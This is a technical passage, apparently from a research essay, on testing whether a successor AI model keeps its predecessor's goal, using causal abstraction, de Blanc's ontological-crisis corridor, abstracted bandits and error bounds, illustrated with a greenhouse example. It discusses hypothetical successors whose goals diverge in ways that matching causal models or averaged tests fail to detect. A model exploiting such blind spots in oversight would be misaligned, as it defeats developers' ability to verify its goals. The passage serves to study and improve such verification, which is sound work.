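We can now state the test formally. Take a fine model with utility v and a coarse model with utility u. State a set of fine interventions that includes every action the agent might take. The two goals count as the same, relative to that set and to the maps τ and ω, if:

1. (τ, ω) is an exact transformation over the stated set.
2. v = a(u∘τ) + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number.

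When both conditions hold, the expected value of v under do(i) is a times the expected value of u under do(ω(i)), plus b, so the two utilities rank every stated intervention, and every gamble between them, in the same way. (The definition takes τ and ω as given, and who may choose them makes a large difference to what a pass is worth.)

If the outcome of every action is certain, we can weaken the second condition to require only that v and u∘τ rank the outcomes in the same order.

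The second condition is easy to check once both utilities are known. We pick two outcomes that the predecessor values differently, use them to solve for a and b, and see whether the same a and b fit every other outcome. The table applies this check to three possible successors, all of which have the causal model described above and so meet the first condition.

| Successor's utility | Cold | Mild | Hot | Result |
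|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3(u∘τ) + 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.2 | same goal |
| −(u∘τ) | 0 | −1 | −0.4 | different goal |
| same order, different spacing | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | same goal only if every result is certain |

For the successor in the top row, cold and mild give a = 3 and b = 2. These predict 3 × 0.4 + 2 = 3.2 for hot, which is right, so the successor passes.

The successor with the utility −(u∘τ) fails because a would have to be −1. It agrees with the predecessor about what each heater does and how likely each temperature is, but it uses that knowledge to keep the greenhouse cold. It ranks full heating above doing nothing and puts a mild greenhouse last. We could not detect this by comparing the causal models, however many interventions we tried, because the models match perfectly.

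The successor in the bottom row passes the weaker condition but not the full one, because it would choose the certain heat over the risky attempt. Likewise, *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) describes an exact abstraction where the best action in one model does not translate to the best action in the other, because the two models assign different numbers to the outcomes.

The number a must be strictly positive. If a could be 0, a successor that valued all outcomes equally would pass against any predecessor. As Jørgensen and colleagues point out, a constant utility is compatible with any behaviour, so attributing one to an agent doesn't help predict what it will do. If the predecessor is indifferent between all outcomes, only a successor that is also indifferent passes.

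Whoever applies the test must also decide which outcomes the second condition has to cover. If nobody can change the temperature except through the heaters, only four of the successor's 12 outcomes can ever occur, and the values of the other eight don't affect its choices. Suppose the successor very strongly prefers a greenhouse that is hot while both heaters are off. It behaves just like its predecessor as long as that outcome is impossible, but quite differently once it learns that it can open the vent to the boiler room. Checking every outcome, including those that the present actions can't produce, is therefore safer.

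### Repeated decisions

The greenhouse example has a single decision, but most AI agents act many times. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a closely related theory for repeated decisions, based on Markov decision processes. At each step of such a process, the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

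Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, considers a map φ from the states of a detailed process to those of a simpler one with the same actions. The map is exact if each action earns the same reward in a detailed state as in its simplified version, and leads to every simplified state with the same probability in both processes. The detailed agent can follow any policy for the simpler process by looking only at simplified states. If φ is exact, the policy's value from a detailed state s equals its value from φ(s) in the simpler process, which makes the detailed values the pullback of the simple ones. The same holds for the values of the best possible policies.

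The proof resembles the argument for a single decision. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state after it. Because φ preserves both rewards and transitions, looking one step ahead in the simple process and then pulling the result back gives the same answer as pulling back first and then looking one step ahead in the detailed process. So the simple process's values, once pulled back, satisfy the detailed process's value equation. Discounting guarantees that this equation has only one solution, so the pulled-back values equal the detailed process's values.

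Zhang's version does not quite fit the greenhouse, where the predecessor turns a dial and the successor switches heaters. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) uses a more general definition, in which the translation of actions can depend on the state. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* explains how to lift a policy from the simple process to the detailed one, and states that an optimal policy remains optimal when lifted. For example, if the predecessor's best policy is to set the dial to 1, the successor can run either heater.

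In these results, a map counts as exact only if the rewards agree, so every exact map passes both halves of the test, with a = 1 and b = 0. Anyone comparing two goals still has to establish that the rewards agree.

When rewards arrive step by step, a positive affine change with other values of a and b should apply to the value of the whole history, not to each step's reward. If the process never ends, changing each reward keeps the policies in the same order. For example, if γ = 0.9, keeping the greenhouse mild forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Replacing each reward r with 3r + 2 raises this total to 50 and changes the value V of any other policy to 3V + 20, so every policy gains the same 20. But if the agent can end the process early, adding a constant to every step can change its goal. An agent that loses 1 per night would rather stop, but it would rather continue if we added 2 to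 each night's reward.

### Several generations

AI developers may replace a model many times, so it helps that pullbacks compose. Suppose there are three successive models, where τ maps the newest model's outcomes to the middle model's, and σ maps the middle model's outcomes to the oldest one's. Pulling a utility w back from the oldest model to the newest in two steps gives (w∘σ)∘τ. This equals w∘(σ∘τ), the result of pulling it back in one step, because both translate the outcome twice and then look up its value under w.

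Applying one positive affine change after another gives a third positive affine change. Suppose the oldest greenhouse model, which only distinguishes cold from warm, values cold at 0 and warm at 1. The next model separates warm into mild and hot. If it values cold, mild and hot at 5, 8 and 8, its utility is 3 times the pullback plus 5, so it passes. If the successor with two heaters then values them at 11, 17 and 17, its utility is 2 times the pullback of the middle model's utility plus 1. It also passes when compared directly with the oldest model, because its utility is 6 times that model's pullback plus 11. Since exact transformations compose too, comparing neighbouring models is enough here, provided that the middle model has the same list of interventions in both comparisons.

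The predecessor in our main example does not fit into this chain. It assigns 1 to mild and 0.4 to hot, while the oldest model can't distinguish them, so the goal changed when the predecessor replaced the oldest model. A successor could change the goal back by assigning 0 to cold and 1 to both mild and hot. Its goal would then differ from the predecessor's but match the oldest model's.

### De Blanc's corridor

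The idea of carrying a utility to a new set of concepts by composing it with a map goes back at least to *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not refer to atoms, and then its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

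Defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, avoids the problem because the set of possible perceptions stays the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. He would rather have programmers specify a utility function in an ontology they understand and have it translated automatically into the others.

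He works out the translation for a simple model with a finite number of hidden states. The agent's action and the current state determine the probability of each next state, and the state determines the probability of each sensor reading. The old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁ have the same actions and sensor readings. In causal abstraction terms, the translation of actions is already fixed and only the translation of states is missing.

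That translation is a stochastic function φ from O₁ to O₀, which sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which gives each new state the average of U over that distribution. An ordinary state map τ is the special case in which every distribution puts all its weight on one state.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models have identical structure, φ should match them up perfectly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. To achieve this, he introduces a second stochastic function in the opposite direction. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse, and he chooses the two functions together so that each model can simulate the other. (Computer scientists call this bisimulation.) Write T₀ and T₁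 for the matrices of transition probabilities for a given action in the two models, and A₀ and A₁ for the matrices of sensor probabilities. The requirements are:

- φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁. If we translate a new state into the old ontology, predict the result of the action there and translate back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts.
- φT₁φ⁻¹ should be close to T₀, for the same reason in reverse.
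- A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀, so that translated states lead to similar sensor readings.

He measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best φ and φ⁻¹ minimise the total divergence over all states, actions and sensor readings. (The printed formula multiplies the sensor matrices by both functions, which doesn't fit their sizes, so the version in his text, given above, is presumably what he meant.)

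De Blanc's example is an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor, which it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end. He says one might make a weaker case for the cell next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer would be counterintuitive.

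He searched for φ and φ⁻¹ with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. It found several local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ maps each new end cell to the corresponding old end cell and splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The old utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so composing it with φ gives 1 in new cell 5 and 0 in the other new cells, as we would expect.

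This goal is easy to carry over because it depends only on a cell that φ translates with certainty. If the agent had instead valued the old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new cells would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. An ordinary state map would have to count the middle cell as either old cell 2 or old cell 3, giving it the same value as one of its neighbours. The stochastic map gives it a value in between, which seems more sensible when the values rise steadily along the corridor.

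De Blanc observes that translating a state and then back nearly recovers the original. This is a fair description of the old cells, which return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but not of the new middle cell. By his own figures, that cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise almost always ends up as one of its neighbours.

The corridor would also fail the exact test. Three steps right from the left end bring the agent to the right end in the old model, but leave it one cell short in the new one. No ordinary state map can match both the movements and the sensor readings. If new cell 1 maps to old cell 1, then for the movements to match, new cells 2, 3 and 4 must map to old cells 2, 3 and 4. But the agent senses a right-hand end in old cell 4 and none in new cell 4. De Blanc's criterion finds the least bad translation between two models that disagree.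 The agent's best plan in both models is still to keep moving right.

He also uses the translation φ for a different purpose, which is to give his agent a utility in its new ontology, where it has none. The new utility therefore equals U∘φ by construction. A successor trained separately already has its own utility, so we have to test whether it agrees with the pullback U∘φ.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it applies only to a certain class of ontologies and would take too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when an agent gets new sensors or motors, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when their states are continuous. He also questions his separation of an agent's uncertainty about which model is correct from its uncertainty about which state the world is in. One might instead use a single large model, assign utilities to only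 some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. He also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their values when they go through ontological crises.

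## Do matching causal models lead to the same choices?

Two causal models can match exactly and still lead to different actions. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Fabio Zennaro and colleagues show how this happens and work out how much two models' expected rewards can differ when the match is imperfect.

### Bandits at two levels of detail

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, and each pick gives a random reward. The agent doesn't know the average rewards at the start, so it has to divide its picks between actions that have given high rewards so far and actions it knows little about. In a causal bandit, the actions are interventions on a causal model, and one of the model's variables is the reward, which serves as the utility here.

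A causally abstracted bandit is a pair of causal bandits, one fine-grained and one coarse, linked by an abstraction. Zennaro and colleagues give the example of an online advertiser that has recorded its campaigns using different variables each time. If the advertiser can relate the causal models for two sets of records, it can use what it learned from one set to make better choices with the other.

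Even if the abstraction is exact, the best action in the fine bandit may translate to an action that is not the best one in the coarse bandit. An agent that keeps using the translated action will then lose the same amount on average in every round, and more data from the fine bandit will not correct the mistake.

### How the best action gets lost

The simplest failure comes from swapping labels. Suppose there are two treatments, 0 and 1, and the reward is either 0 or 1. Treatment 0 pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.62, and treatment 1 does so with probability 0.38. The coarse model has the same treatments, rewards and probabilities. Now let the abstraction swap both pairs of labels, so that treatment 0 becomes treatment 1, reward 0 becomes reward 1, and vice versa. Then we can take either route from treatment 0 in the fine model:

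- Intervene first and translate afterwards. The fine reward is 1 with probability 0.62, so the translated reward is 0 with probability 0.62 and 1 with probability 0.38.
- Translate first and intervene afterwards. Treatment 0 becomes treatment 1, which pays 1 with probability 0.38 in the coarse model.

The two routes give the same result for both treatments, so the abstraction is exact. But it maps the best treatment in the fine model to the worst treatment in the coarse model.

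This trick relies on a symmetry where treatment 1 gives no reward exactly as often as treatment 0 gives one. Zennaro and colleagues think such symmetries are unlikely in practice, and they point out that requiring the translation of rewards to preserve their order rules the trick out. Our test also rules it out. The coarse utility pulls back to 1 minus the fine one, so the number a in the second condition would have to be −1.

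Preserving the order of the rewards is not enough to guarantee the same choices. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 for certain, and action b gives 0 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the abstraction keeps the actions the same but relabels the rewards 0, 1 and 2 as 0, 1 and 10.

| Reward values | Mean of action a | Mean of action b | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
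| 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | a |
| 0, 1 and 10 | 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | b |

Both models give the same probabilities for every action and rank the three rewards in the same order. They differ only in the size of the top reward, which is enough to change the best action.

The counterexample in the paper also merges two rewards. The fine rewards are 1, 1.1 and 1.2. The first action gives them with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4, for a mean of 1.115, and the second with probabilities 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, for a mean of 1.1, so the first action is better. The abstraction maps 1 and 1.1 to 0, and 1.2 to 1. The means become 0.4 and 0.45, so the second action is now better. The printed proof mistakenly names the first action as the coarse optimum, although its numbers give the second. The fine utility is not constant on the fibres here, because 1 and 1.1 map to the same coarse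 reward.

A positive affine change can't cause either problem, because it multiplies the gap in expected utility between any two actions by the same positive number, so their ranking stays the same. The uneven relabelling fails because it makes the step from 1 to 2 nine times as large as the step from 0 to 1, which favours actions that gamble on the top reward. The counterexamples don't contradict the expected-utility identity of the previous section, because in each of them the causal models meet the first condition of the test but the utilities fail the second.

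### Copying estimates instead of actions

Zennaro and colleagues also try two other ways of using the fine bandit. In one, the coarse agent copies every move the fine agent makes as it learns. The coarse agent collects real rewards from these moves, so it can identify its best action even if the fine agent's best action translates to a different one. But as the fine agent settles on an action, the coarse agent settles on the translation of that action. The coarse agent's total loss therefore grows more slowly than the number of rounds only if the fine agent's best action translates to the coarse agent's best.

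The other way is to translate the estimated average rewards. A straight line fitted through the pairs of fine and coarse reward values converts the fine averages, and the coarse agent starts learning from the converted values. The error in a converted average is at most the abstraction error plus the line's average error on the true reward values. If the abstraction is exact and the line fits perfectly, the conversion is exact. This is the affine condition again, except that the line may also slope downwards. With the swapped labels, for example, the line converts 0.62 into 0.38, so the coarse agent learns that the translated treatment is poor.

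In a simulation, the converted averages helped when the fine rewards were 0, 1 and 2. When the researchers changed the rewards to 0.4, 0.5 and 10, which no suitable line fits closely, the agent did worse than one that learned from scratch. The methods beat learning from scratch on an advertising problem, where the fine model was based on data from Adobe and the coarse model ignored when the advertisements went out and simplified the campaign's products and purposes.

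### When the models match only roughly

Two separately trained AI models will almost never match exactly, so a test that required an exact match would fail almost every successor. Scientists also have to work with inexact matches. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a coarse model of El Niño, the climate pattern in the Pacific, that other researchers derived from detailed maps of wind and sea temperature. The model's predictions are informative but imperfect. The ideal gas law is also inaccurate for real gases, but engineers still rely on it.

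Beckers and colleagues therefore measure the mismatch between the fine and coarse models. For each fine intervention and background condition, they calculate the coarse outcome in two ways. They run the fine model and translate its result into coarse terms, and they translate the intervention and background condition first and then run the coarse model. The abstraction error is the largest distance between the two results, and it is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact.

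Suppose the second heater in the greenhouse is slightly stronger than the first, so T = H1 + 1.1·H2. One heater alone gives a temperature of 1 or 1.1, and both give 2.1. The coarse model has only one temperature for each dial position, so its best values are 0, 1.05 and 2.1. As before, τ counts the heaters that are on and leaves the temperature unchanged. The two routes differ by 0.05 when either heater runs alone and agree for the other settings, so the worst-case error is 0.05.

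In this example, each coarse variable has its own group of fine variables. Beckers and colleagues prove that in such cases some fine model with the same variables but different equations would match the coarse model exactly, so we can always attribute the mismatch to the fine model's equations. Here the replacement equation is T = 1.05·(H1 + H2), in which the heaters are equally strong.

When the models include probabilities, the error can be averaged over several things. Beckers and colleagues define one error that averages over the background conditions and then takes the worst intervention. Another is the probability that the two routes differ by more than some tolerance, again for the worst intervention. A third also averages over the different ways of carrying out a coarse intervention. For instance, someone could in principle set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing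 the rest, but a heater with a fan almost never does that, so the average gives that possibility very little weight.

All these errors depend on how we measure distance between outcomes, which Beckers and colleagues leave to the user. A researcher who doesn't care about a variable can give it a weight of zero. To compare goals, the obvious choice is to measure distance in utility, so that each disagreement is weighted by how much it could change the value of an action.

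In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) object to choosing a distance for a particular purpose. They argue that if we know what a model is for, we can judge it directly by the actions it leads us to choose. They cite Kinney and Watson (2020), who argue in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that an existing method for deriving coarse causes from detailed data sometimes merges things we need to keep apart for practical purposes, and sometimes separates things we could usefully merge.

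Rischel and Weichwald prefer the Jensen–Shannon distance, which doesn't require such a choice and reflects how easily someone could tell two distributions apart. They explain it with a guessing game. One player picks an intervention and secretly flips a coin to decide whether to carry it out in reality or simulate it with the model. The other player sees the result and says how likely it is to be real, and the model is worse if that player can guess more accurately.

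Their measure is a poor fit for comparing goals, though it suits a model that may serve many purposes. In our greenhouse, the first heater gives a temperature of exactly 1 and the coarse model predicts exactly 1.05. The second player could tell these apart every time, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. The distance would also be 1 if the coarse model predicted 2.1. An agent that cares about the temperature would find the first error trivial and the second serious.

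### How much error a choice can bear

Zennaro and colleagues split the possible disagreement about rewards into two parts. In the terms used here, with a fine utility v and a coarse utility u, they are:

- The interventional error e. For each action i, compare the distribution of u(τ(X)) under do(i) with the distribution of u(Y) under do(ω(i)). The error e is the largest distance between them, and it is zero if the causal models match exactly.
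- The reward discrepancy s. For each action i, compare the distribution of v(X) under do(i) with the distribution of u(τ(X)) under the same intervention. The discrepancy s is the largest distance between them, and it is zero if v equals the pullback of u.

The distance between two reward distributions is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root mean square of how far probability has to move along the scale of rewards to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is never smaller than the difference between the two means. So an action's expected reward changes by at most s when we replace v with the pullback, and by at most e when we then move to the coarse model, for a total change of at most e + s.

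The discrepancy s compares raw numbers, so we have to put both utilities on the same scale first. The successor that values cold, mild and hot at 10, 30 and 18 has the same goal as its predecessor, but it values a mild greenhouse at 30 where the predecessor values it at 1, so s is at least 29. If we subtract 10 from the successor's values and divide by 20, s falls to zero.

Now we can say when an imperfect match still preserves the best action. In moving from one model to the other, the best action can lose up to e + s and the runner-up can gain up to e + s. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 2(e + s). From this Zennaro and colleagues derive a sufficient condition: the best action stays best if e + s is at most half the smallest gap between it and a worse action. (Their proof requires e + s to be strictly less than half the gap. If the two are equal, the actions may tie.)

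In the greenhouse with the stronger heater, suppose that both models have the same utility for temperature, and that a change in temperature changes the utility by at most twice as much. The coarse model's temperature is off by at most 0.05, so its expected utility for any action is off by at most 0.1. If the best action in the coarse model leads every other action by more than 0.2, it is also the best action in the other model.

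For instance, if the coarse model values cold, mild and hot at 0, 1 and 0.4, running one heater leads by 0.6. But suppose it values one heater at 0.5 and both at 0.42, and the utility rises with a slope of 2 around a temperature of 1.05. The first heater alone gives a temperature of 1, which is worth only 0.4. A successor that followed the coarse advice by running that heater would do worse than if it had run both. (In this particular greenhouse a lead of more than 0.1 would be enough, because the coarse model is exactly right about two of the three dial positions. Someone who knew only the worst-case error would have to allow for mistakes on both sides.)

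If τ rounded the temperatures 1 and 1.1 to 1.05, the causal models would match exactly and e would be zero. But if a successor values 1 and 1.1 differently, its utility would then vary between temperatures that τ treats as the same, and the same discrepancy of up to 0.1 would appear in s. This is a reason to report the sum, since whoever chooses τ can shift the disagreement between e and s.

The published condition measures the gap in the fine model, so it can fail even when the two models agree on the best choice. This happens in the greenhouse example if the utility is piecewise linear through the coarse values 0, 1 and 0.4. The first heater alone then has a utility of about 0.952 and the second about 0.971. The smallest gap is about 0.019, much less than the error, so the condition fails. But both actions translate to do(H = 1), which is the coarse model's best action. The strict form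 of the condition can never hold when the best action shares its translation with a slightly worse one, because both values lie within e + s of the same coarse value. Measuring the lead in the coarse model, as we did above, avoids this problem and guarantees that every fine action that translates to the coarse model's best action is better than every fine action that doesn't.

### Using a coarse model to narrow the search

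In a follow-up paper, *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) turn these bounds into a method for making decisions. They consider an agent with a realistic model that takes a lot of computation to run and a coarse one that takes little. They prove that the best fine action translates to a coarse action whose value is within 2(e + s) of the coarse optimum. The agent can therefore explore the coarse model first, discard every coarse action whose value is more than 2(e + s) below the optimum, and search only among the fine actions that translate to the remaining coarse ones.

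In the greenhouse with the stronger heater, 2(e + s) is 0.2. If the dial positions are worth 0, 1 and 0.4, the agent can discard the first and last and only has to find out which heater is better on its own. If full heating were worth 0.9, the agent would have to keep it as a candidate.

Dyer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated epidemic. The fine model had ten regions with 100 people each, and the agent had to choose one region to lock down to keep total infections low. The coarse model had four regions with 50 people each and used time steps four times as long. After 20 trials in the coarse model, the agent made 100 choices in the fine one. When it discarded actions strictly enough, it lost less than an agent that used a standard learning method on all ten regions. This advantage shrank as it discarded actions more leniently.

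This was a favourable case, because the best fine region happened to lie within the best coarse region. The experiment shows that a good abstraction can save effort, but not how often abstractions preserve the best action.

Their proofs also bound the loss when the best action does change. An agent that takes the action the coarse model ranks highest loses at most 2(e + s) of expected reward compared with its own best action. With the stronger heater, that is at most 0.2. For comparing goals, the size of this loss may matter more than whether the two models pick the same action, since two actions of almost equal value can easily swap ranks with little effect on reward.

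### Errors over several generations

Exact abstractions compose without error, so a chain of perfect successors stays perfect. If each step has a small error, we would like the total error to be no more than the sum of the errors at each step. This holds for some ways of measuring error but not others.

Rischel and Weichwald give an example with two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature. Their settings and the temperature all run from 1 to 100. The temperature is nearly always 1 unless the first air conditioner is set to 100, and high temperatures are most likely when both are set to 100. A modeller simplifies this model by ignoring the second air conditioner's effect on the temperature, then simplifies it again by ignoring the first one's effect as well.

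Rischel and Weichwald first measure the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as de Blanc did in his corridor example. With both air conditioners set to 100, the first simplification has an error of 0.22 and the second 0.39, but the two together have an error of 1.52. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, and the twice-simplified model gives a chance of about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give about 1%.) They prove that two steps with arbitrarily small errors can combine to give an arbitrarily large error.

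The Jensen–Shannon distance works better here, giving errors of 0.2 and 0.22 for the two steps and 0.37 for both together, which is less than their sum. Rischel and Weichwald prove that for their kind of abstraction, the combined error under this distance never exceeds the sum.

For distances measured on a scale, such as temperature or utility, errors add up in this way only if the translations don't stretch the scale. Beckers and colleagues show that if a detailed model is slightly wrong and we apply an exact abstraction to it, the error grows by the largest factor by which τ stretches the difference between the right and the wrong outcomes. For example, if a model's utility is u and its successor's is 20u + 10, an error of 0.01 on the first model's scale becomes 0.2 on the successor's. We therefore have to convert all errors to the first model's scale before adding them up across generations.

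Suppose each generation's expected utilities differ from the previous generation's by at most 0.01 for every action. After n generations, an action's expected utility can have moved by up to 0.01 × n, so the gap between two actions can have shrunk by up to twice that. If the original model's favourite action leads by 0.2, it is guaranteed to stay the favourite as long as 2 × 0.01 × n is less than 0.2, which holds for nine generations. After ten, the two best actions could be tied, and after eleven they could have changed places. Halving the error to 0.005 would extend the guarantee to 19 generations.

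These are worst cases. If the errors pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the drift after nine generations would typically be around 0.03 instead of 0.09. But developers may train successive models in similar ways, which could make the errors all point in the same direction, so it would be unwise to rely on cancellation. It is safer to compare new models with the original periodically, as well as comparing each one with its immediate predecessor. Comparing with the original replaces the accumulated bound with a single measured error, but it requires a direct translation between models several generations apart.

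Errors can also go unnoticed within a single comparison. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves that two causal models can agree perfectly about the effects of X on Y and of Y on Z, and still disagree about the effect of X on Z. For example, suppose that in the fine model of a greenhouse, an automatic heating mode keeps it warm on sunny days and cool on cloudy ones, which are equally common. The plants thrive when the temperature suits the weather, so they always thrive in automatic mode. In the coarse model, automatic mode makes the greenhouse warm half the time at random, and the plants thrive half the time whatever the temperature.

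Both models predict that switching to automatic mode makes the greenhouse warm half the time, and that the plants thrive half the time if someone fixes the temperature. But the fine model predicts that the plants always thrive in automatic mode, while the coarse one predicts that they thrive only half the time. So we have to check the effect of each action on everything the utility depends on, not only each link in the chain of causes.

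### Why an average error says little about choices

Testing a sample of interventions and reporting the average error is reasonable for many scientific purposes. Beckers and colleagues point out that abstractions are often meant to leave out rare special cases, such as a room with one superheated corner.

But an agent that maximises its utility picks the action with the highest expected utility, not a random one, and that action may well be a special case. If a successor had a use for a superheated corner and could control the airflow, it would produce one on purpose, even if a heater with a fan would rarely do so by accident. Neither Beckers and colleagues nor Rischel and Weichwald discuss this problem.

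Between them, the two air conditioners have 10,000 combinations of settings. The twice-simplified model predicts the same average temperature, about 1.01, for all of them. Working from the paper's formulas, we can compare this with the original model:

| Settings | Number of combinations | Average temperature in the original model | Error of the simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First air conditioner below 100 | 9,900 | 1.01 | 0.004 |
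| First at 100, second below 100 | 99 | 1.36 | 0.35 |
| Both at 100 | 1 | 3.17 | 2.16 |

The error averages only about 0.007 over all the combinations, but it is about 300 times that when both air conditioners are set to 100. An agent that has the original model and wants the room as warm as possible will choose that combination. A tester who tried 100 combinations at random would have a 99% chance of missing it.

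If we average over n equally weighted actions, an average error of ε can hide an error of n × ε on a single action, so the average is less informative about the action a successor will choose when it has more options. With 1,000 possible actions and an average error of 0.001, one action could be off by a whole unit of utility, which is the difference between a cold greenhouse and a mild one.

This is why e and s are both defined as the worst case over all actions, which also makes them hard to measure. The method of Dyer and colleagues has a guarantee only if the agent knows the worst-case error in advance. They suggest that an expert might supply an upper limit, but they admit that this is unrealistic for black-box models that are hard to interpret, and that estimating the error by experiment takes a lot of work because the estimate has to hold for every intervention. We could reduce the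 work by focusing on the actions that either model ranks near the top, since an agent might take those, but we would need to know what each model values.

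## What if each model draws distinctions that the other lacks?

Suppose the successor keeps the predecessor's values for temperature but slightly dislikes the second heater, perhaps because it is noisy. Its utility is v = u(T) − 0.1·H2.

| Heaters running | Temperature | Pullback of the predecessor's utility | Successor's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
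| second only | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| both | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The successor would rather reach a temperature of 1 with the first heater, a preference the predecessor could not have had. The successor fails the test because v is not constant on that fibre.

Yet both models rank the dial settings in the same order, with one heater first, then leaving the heating alone, then full heating, and no heating last. On a strict view, the successor still has a different goal, but on a tolerant view it has a more refined form of the same goal, as long as it agrees with the predecessor about the options that the predecessor could describe.

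The tolerant view is appealing because the predecessor's goal never distinguished between the heaters. A gardener who wants a warm greenhouse may come to prefer one heater after learning that there are two, but we wouldn't say she had stopped wanting warmth. The strict view would rule out any successor whose goal depends on something its predecessor couldn't represent, even if the predecessor's goal would also have depended on it had the predecessor been able to represent it.

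But the new preference can lead the successor to make choices that are worse by the predecessor's standard. Suppose the first heater fails with probability f, leaving the greenhouse cold, and the second never fails. The predecessor would choose the second heater however small f was. The successor values the first heater at 1 − f and the second at 0.9, so it chooses the first whenever f is below 0.1. It accepts up to a 10% risk of a cold greenhouse to avoid some noise. If we reduced its dislike of the noise from 0.1 to 0.001, it would still accept a risk of up to 0.1%.

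The same argument works for any agent that maximises expected utility. If the agent prefers one outcome to another in the same fibre, it will give up a small enough chance of something the predecessor wanted to get the outcome it prefers. If the preference only broke ties, any change in probability, however small, would override it, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions rule out. So if the tolerant view requires agreement on every gamble where the predecessor has a preference, it becomes the strict view.

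A workable tolerant view therefore needs a limit on the loss it accepts. If we add 0.05 to v, it lies within 0.05 of the pullback for all four heater settings, and no other positive affine change does better. By the bound in the previous section, the successor's choices can lose at most 0.1 by the predecessor's standards, which is the loss from the unreliable heater when f is 0.1. Whether 0.1 is acceptable depends on what the greenhouse is for, so it seems best to report the number alongside the strict verdict.

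### Small worlds

Leonard Savage, who founded Bayesian decision theory, restricted it to what he called small worlds. Binmore (2007) explains in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* that Savage drew the distinction with two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". A world is small if an agent can always look before it leaps, and large otherwise. Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, but modern Bayesians do so routinely, as Binmore (2017) complains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*.

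The predecessor's model is a small world, one that leaves out distinctions that exist in a larger world. Its single outcome "one heater on, temperature 1" is, in the larger world, a gamble over which heater is running. An agent that maximises expected utility can give that gamble its average value.

Suppose a successor likes the first heater as much as it dislikes the second, so that its utility is u(T) + 0.1·(H1 − H2). The first heater alone is worth 1.1 to it and the second alone 0.9. If a coin decides which one runs, "one heater" is worth 1 on average, and the successor's utility in the small world is identical to the predecessor's. This agreement lasts only while something other than the successor decides which heater runs. When the successor can pick the heater itself, "one heater" is worth 1.1. The predecessor was indifferent between a hot greenhouse and a 40% chance of a mild one,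 but this successor would be indifferent at a chance of about 36%.

Averaging also works only for agents that maximise expected utility. Some philosophers defend a rival theory, risk-weighted expected utility, which lets an agent give less weight to the chance of a good result. *Risk writ large* argues that this theory depends on the level of description. One natural way of restating a famous set of gambles in terms of the larger world makes a rule meant to be cautious risk-seeking.

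The greenhouse example is simpler. Suppose the agent squares the probability of the better result. A coin toss between 1.1 and 0.9 is then worth 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.95 to it. If we describe the toss as a certain outcome worth 1, the agent prefers it to a certain 0.97, but if we mention the coin, the agent prefers the 0.97. To test such an agent, we would first have to choose how much detail to include when describing its options.

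A successor can also discover things that its predecessor had no idea of, which philosophers call growing awareness. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, a doctoral thesis, treats this as one of three kinds of uncertainty that don't fit into Savage's small worlds. The agent's list of possible states is incomplete, so something unforeseen can happen. (The other two are not having a single probability for each state and not knowing what an action would lead to in each state.)

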